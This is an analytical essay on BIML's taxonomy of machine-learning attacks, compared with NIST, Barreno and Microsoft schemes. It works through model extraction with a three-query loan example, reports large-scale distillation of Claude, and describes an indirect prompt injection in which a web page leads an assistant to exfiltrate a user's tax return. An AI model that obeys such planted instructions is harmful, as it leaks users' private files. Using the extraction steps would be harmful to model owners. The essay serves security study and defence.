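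The equal mix of "in" and "out" records makes the attack look more reliable than it would if most records were "out". Against Google's model for 100 shopping styles, the attack found 99.4% of the training records and wrongly marked about 7% of the others as "in". At the same error rates, if only one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, about seven out of eight "in" verdicts would be wrong. An attacker could still learn a lot from a short list of likely candidates, but couldn't trust the results of testing a whole city.

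Some attacks recover the contents of the training data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked kernel logistic regression, a less common kind of model that calculates each answer by comparing the input with stored training examples. One model stored 20 images of handwritten digits. The researchers treated the pixels as unknowns, solved for them from the model's answers, and recovered images that clearly resembled the originals. Large language models can leak training data more directly, by reproducing passages word for word. The attacker then doesn't need a candidate record to test, and can learn something new.

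### Model: three questions to copy a loan model

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's parameters or its behaviour. For simple models, Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying the parameters can take only school algebra. Suppose the bank estimates the probability p that an applicant will repay a loan from two numbers, income x₁ and existing debt x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses logistic regression, one of the most common kinds of model:

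p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

The secret parameters are w₁, w₂ and b. A competitor who sees p can calculate the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Each answer gives one linear equation, so three well-chosen applications are enough to solve for the parameters.

| Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Bank's answer p | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
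| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2, so w₂ = −1 |

The competitor can now predict the bank's answer to any application. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the log-odds are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the bank would put the chance of repayment at 50%.

Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of such models with 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. They also attacked models on Amazon's service, where 650 queries in one case and 1,485 in another produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. The researchers had trained these models in their own accounts, but the service treated them like any customer's.

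Hiding the probabilities slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. When a service returned only a label, Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for some kinds of model they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

A copy also helps with the manipulation attacks. Eykholt's team needed the parameters of its classifiers to design the stop-sign stickers, and a copy gives an attacker parameters to use. In the loan example, a dishonest applicant could see from the copy that a given increase in income raises the log-odds twice as much as an equal reduction in debt, and so would exaggerate income first. The applicant could also test false figures on the copy without the bank seeing the failed attempts. In 2019, McGraw and colleagues listed this use, enabling white-box attacks on a black-box model, as one purpose of extraction.

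Copying a model can also help an attacker extract its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied the face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and then ran the face-recovery attack on their copy. The faces looked the same as those recovered from the original model, and recovering all 40 took about a twentieth of the queries that attacking the original directly would have needed.

That copy did not contain the original's parameters. The original had 412,160 of them, and the researchers had too few equations to determine them all. Many different sets would have fitted the answers, and the researchers found one whose probabilities were very close to the original's, which was enough for the face attack.

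### Copying a commercial language model

Companies can also copy a large language model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies distilled Anthropic's model Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

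The requests concentrated on what Claude did best, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning through problems. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave the company worked examples as well as results. It also had Claude grade answers so the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

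Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and similar evidence, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. It also had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, which names the same three companies and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Later that month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

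Several parties have made the accusation, so large-scale copying likely took place. It is less clear how much it contributed to the resulting models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector.

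Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone obtained Claude's parameters. A distilled model has its own structure and parameters, and it learns only the behaviour its makers asked about. Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse. A distilled model is also less reliable than an exact copy for planning manipulation attacks. An input that fools an exact copy of the bank's model will fool the bank, but an input that fools a distilled language model may not work on the original.

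These campaigns are hard to prevent through design because the answers that train a competitor's model are the same answers that customers pay for. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and a single request for data analysis looks harmless. Anthropic therefore relies largely on operational measures, such as looking for repeated patterns across many accounts and checking who its customers are. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers, which would be closer to the design work BIML had in mind.

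## How the taxonomy was revised and where it falls short

### From six categories to 78 risks

In their January 2020 risk analysis, McGraw and colleagues kept the six categories and fitted them to a diagram of a generic ML system with nine components. Five are things or collections of things: raw data, the datasets that engineers make from it, inputs, the model and outputs. The other four are processes: assembling the datasets, learning, evaluation and inference (running the finished model on new inputs). They matched Google's translation software to the diagram to show that it fits real systems. In that example, the raw data included Wikipedia articles and news, dataset assembly involved pairing sentences in two languages and cutting words into smaller pieces, and the outputs were sentences in the target language.

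BIML marked each manipulation attack at the component the attacker tampers with, and drew each extraction attack as a flow of information out of the system. It also linked manipulation to a loss of integrity, meaning that the system no longer behaves as intended, and extraction to a loss of confidentiality. Security specialists traditionally also protect availability, meaning that legitimate users can use the system when they need it, but the taxonomy has no category for attacks on it.

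The 2020 analysis also separates attacks from risks. An attack compromises a system by exploiting several risks in a coordinated way. For example, the fraudster who plants false repayment records before the bank trains its loan model may rely on a data source that nobody checks, stored records that too many people can edit, and test data that contains the same false records and so lets the bad model pass its evaluation. McGraw and colleagues list versions of all three risks, and fixing any one of them could stop the attack. This makes risks more useful than attacks to someone designing a system.

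Some risks don't require an attacker. For example, if a model's outputs end up in its training data, the model is trained on its own mistakes. McGraw and colleagues cite Google Translate, which supposedly trained on web pages it had translated. They call this a rumour but state it as fact a page later.

BIML counts 78 risks in total, which matches its numbering only if the count includes ten that affect the whole system. Raw data has 13, the most of any component, which fits BIML's view that data matter more to security than the learning algorithm does.

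### Two critical readings

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He called it an important step but found the list of risks hard to use. Some entries overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, since insecure storage obviously threatens confidentiality. Others are different kinds of things, since a text encoding is something an attacker could exploit and a legal problem is a consequence of something going wrong. He also found some of the names odd, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data. He concluded that the work was more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool.

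Shostack compared BIML's work with STRIDE, an older checklist whose name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers can go through six threats in a meeting, but a list of 78 risks is closer to a reference work, and McGraw and colleagues admit that theirs is dauntingly long. Their list of six attack categories is short enough to use as a checklist, which makes any omission more serious, because people use checklists to remind them of threats they would otherwise forget.

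In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) reviewed 141 papers and reprinted BIML's top ten risks. They thought BIML's analysis could serve as a framework for finding risks, but said it "lacks an in-depth consideration to design, implement and field" ML systems, much the same criticism BIML had made of Papernot.

The criticism is largely fair. McGraw and colleagues suggest controls for many of the risks to individual components, but these are often very brief. One reads, in full, "Protect your data sources if you can." They give no separate controls for the ten system-wide risks. But they offered the analysis as a starting point and said that every ML design deserves its own. Chen and Babar's figures also support BIML's view that research was lopsided. Of the 52 papers they found on security threats, 45 dealt with attacks on data or models and only seven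 with attacks on the wider system.

### Rival schemes

BIML was not the first to sort attacks on ML. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, had classified them in three ways:

- **Influence:** a causative attack alters training, while an exploratory attack exploits the system without altering its training.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the system, while an availability attack makes it unusable, usually by causing it to block legitimate inputs.
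- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns particular inputs, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

The combinations give eight classes. Most of the examples involve spam filters. In one, a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages containing the same words in a different order. A filter that looks only at individual words learns to accept those words and later lets the advertisement through. This is a causative integrity attack, which BIML calls training data manipulation.

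The scheme had no class for attacks that steal secrets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues acknowledged the omission and added privacy as a third kind of security violation. Three of them had worked on the original scheme.

In October 2019, two months after BIML's article, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more elaborate draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). It described each attack by its target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. It treated consequences separately, because what an attack achieves depends on the defences as well as on the attacker's intentions.

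McGraw and colleagues responded to the NIST draft in their risk analysis. They found the draft helpful for navigating the research literature, but argued that a simpler scheme, based on where and how an attacker compromises a system, was better for people trying to secure one. They also said that their "how" corresponded well to NIST's consequences. The match is only partial, because Tabassi and colleagues list violations of availability as well as of integrity and confidentiality.

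*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence that practitioners can also use a longer scheme. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, listed 11 deliberate attacks and six accidental failures, then revised the list after trying it with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They report that Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers check ML systems for these threats before release. This is better evidence of practical value than BIML's judgement that six categories are easier to apply.

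They also recorded whether each of the 11 attacks breaks a traditional rule about access, and seven do not. Copying a model through ordinary queries, for example, breaks no such rule, so a password will not stop it. BIML's taxonomy does not make this distinction, which a designer could use to see where ordinary access controls will fail.

Their entry on poisoning also helps settle how to classify the attack on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. They write that Tay's later conversations were tainted because it had been trained on some of its past ones. If so, BIML was right in 2019 to call the attack training data manipulation.

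NIST withdrew its draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new taxonomy. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats predictive AI, such as the bank's loan model, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI it adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. It also classifies attacks by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. Its index has 36 entries, and the same technique can appear under several goals.

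The table shows which matters each scheme covers.

| Scheme | Availability | Attacker's knowledge | Flaws in ordinary software | Accidental failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIML's six categories | No | No | No | No |
| Barreno and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tabassi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |

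### A web page that steals files

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant that can open their files to summarise a web page. An attacker has hidden instructions on the page for the assistant to find the user's tax return, add its contents to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and open that address. The assistant does so, and the server records the address with the tax return in it.

This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They cite research in which such an attack forced a model to send out data a user had uploaded.

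In BIML's taxonomy, the attack starts as input manipulation, because the page is a malicious input that makes a working system do something unintended. But the harm is extraction, because a secret is stolen. The closest category is input extraction, since the assistant has to read the tax return before sending it. However, BIML had in mind an attacker who works out a secret input from a public output. Here the attacker has nothing to work out and sees the output only because the manipulation succeeded. The match is worse if the hidden text tells the assistant to email the file as an attachment without opening it. The file is then never an input, part of the training data or part of the model, so no extraction category covers it.

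Barreno's scheme also covers only part of the attack. The attack is exploratory because the attacker does not touch the training. It is targeted if the page is meant for one person's assistant and indiscriminate if it is meant for anyone's. If a filter screens web pages for hidden instructions and misses the ones on this page, the attack on the filter is a standard integrity violation. The 2010 version has no class for the leak itself. The privacy class that Huang and colleagues added covers the leak if we read their definition broadly, since it includes the secrecy of a system's users. However, they explain the class as inferring information used in learning, and the tax return was not used in learning.

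NIST's 2025 taxonomy fits these attacks best. Under privacy, it lists attacks that make a system leak information from connected resources, and gives the example of an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker. It also lists indirect prompt injection under integrity and availability, and describes one variant as "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks". NIST's taxonomy had the advantage of coming after researchers had demonstrated these attacks, whereas BIML's came before assistants of this kind were in use.

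BIML's difficulty also comes from its division into manipulation and extraction, which combines what an attacker does with what the attacker gains. For the loan applicant, changing the model's decision is both the method and the aim, but the web page manipulates the assistant to extract a file. The 2019 NIST draft could record the method and the consequence separately, a complication that BIML wanted to avoid. Separating them helps the designer, because preventing the assistant from opening outside addresses or sending messages keeps the tax return private even if the hidden text still takes control of it.

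BIML could fix this and keep its scheme simple by letting an attack have both a manipulated target and an extracted secret, and by adding connected resources to the list of targets. Its longer list of risks already came close to identifying the underlying weakness. In the system-wide risks, McGraw and colleagues warned that data may be wrongly encoded in a command, or a command in data, and that "bad things happen in security" when the two are mixed.

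### Defects and choices of scope

The taxonomy's lack of a category for denial of service is a defect. BIML's decision to leave out attacks on hardware and software frameworks does not excuse it, because attackers can also deny service through a model's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down and require only the ability to send it inputs. An attacker can also use a hidden prompt to tell an assistant to carry out a long, pointless task before it answers. These attacks do not fit BIML's definition of input manipulation, which requires a different output from the one intended, because the eventual answer may be correct.

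Poisoning can also make a system useless. Huang and colleagues describe emails filled with ordinary words that train a spam filter to block legitimate messages, until the user turns the filter off. BIML's definition of data manipulation covers this method because it includes impairing a system's behaviour. But nothing in the taxonomy would prompt someone using it as a checklist to ask whether an attacker could stop the system from working. Denial of service does appear in the 2020 analysis, as the last of the system-wide risks, with a warning that an organisation may not be able to recover when an ML system it relies on fails.

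Tampering with outputs is a less clear case. An attacker who intercepts the bank's decisions and changes "refuse" to "approve" does not need to know anything about ML, so BIML could reasonably have left this to ordinary network security. Still, its omission from the taxonomy is a defect by BIML's own account. McGraw and colleagues call an attack on the output the "second most obvious direct attack" on an ML system and include it in their top ten risks. They also give a reason specific to ML, which is that a false answer is harder to notice when nobody understands how a model reaches its answers. Outputs are one of the nine components in their diagram, so adding them as a target would be easy.

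The taxonomy leaves out the attacker's knowledge, which is a choice of scope. What an attacker knows depends on the particular system, and the bank can note beside each category what outsiders can see. Adding knowledge as a third dimension with only two values, white box and black box, would double the number of categories to 12 and still leave out the many systems in between.

BIML also chose to leave out attacks on infrastructure, and said so openly. Vassilev and colleagues made nearly the same choice in 2025, leaving attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. The six categories are therefore not enough on their own. An attacker who can download the bank's model from a badly protected server has no reason to reconstruct it from queries, and a bank that considered only BIML's version of model extraction would miss this easier theft. The 2020 analysis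 partly makes up for the omission by including insecure data storage and poorly protected servers among its risks.

### Documented influence and the 2026 paper

The clearest record of BIML's involvement in a wider scheme is from October 2020, when Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Microsoft had produced this framework with the non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations, and MITRE names BIML as one of the 11. The project's introduction, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), lists McGraw, Figueroa, Shepardson and Bonett as contributors, along with Papernot. The matrix was meant to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks, operational work that BIML considered insufficient on its own. These records do not show that BIML's six categories shaped the matrix.

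BIML later wrote a separate report on large language models, which lists 81 risks, according to *Security Risks of Using Large Language Models* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024). In *No Security Meter for AI* (May 2026), BIML argues that no benchmark can show whether a company's AI is secure. It cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to exploit eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents and get near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Those benchmarks measure ability, not security, so the finding supports BIML's case only indirectly. BIML reasons that security is even harder to score than ability because it depends on the whole system.

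In the paper, BIML again compares AI security with early software security, this time in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows, a common programming error, and on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. BIML sees the same narrow focus in today's attention to prompt injection and red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Over the following decades, software specialists moved on to examining code, analysing designs and comparing how companies build software. BIML thinks AI security will probably develop in a similar way, but that even then no meter will exist.

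The argument has reached readers outside BIML. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog, in *On AI Security* (2026). A month before the paper came out, Fortune (2026) cited McGraw's point that benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure it is. The same article described overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations, with little agreement on where to start. That strengthens the case for a short scheme like BIML's, as long as it does not omit a whole class of attack.

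The comparison with 1998 fairly describes where attention goes, but it understates how much design advice has progressed. Because no current defence stops every prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers plan for attacks that succeed. Designers could divide the work between models with different permissions, so that the one reading an unfamiliar web page has no access to the user's files.
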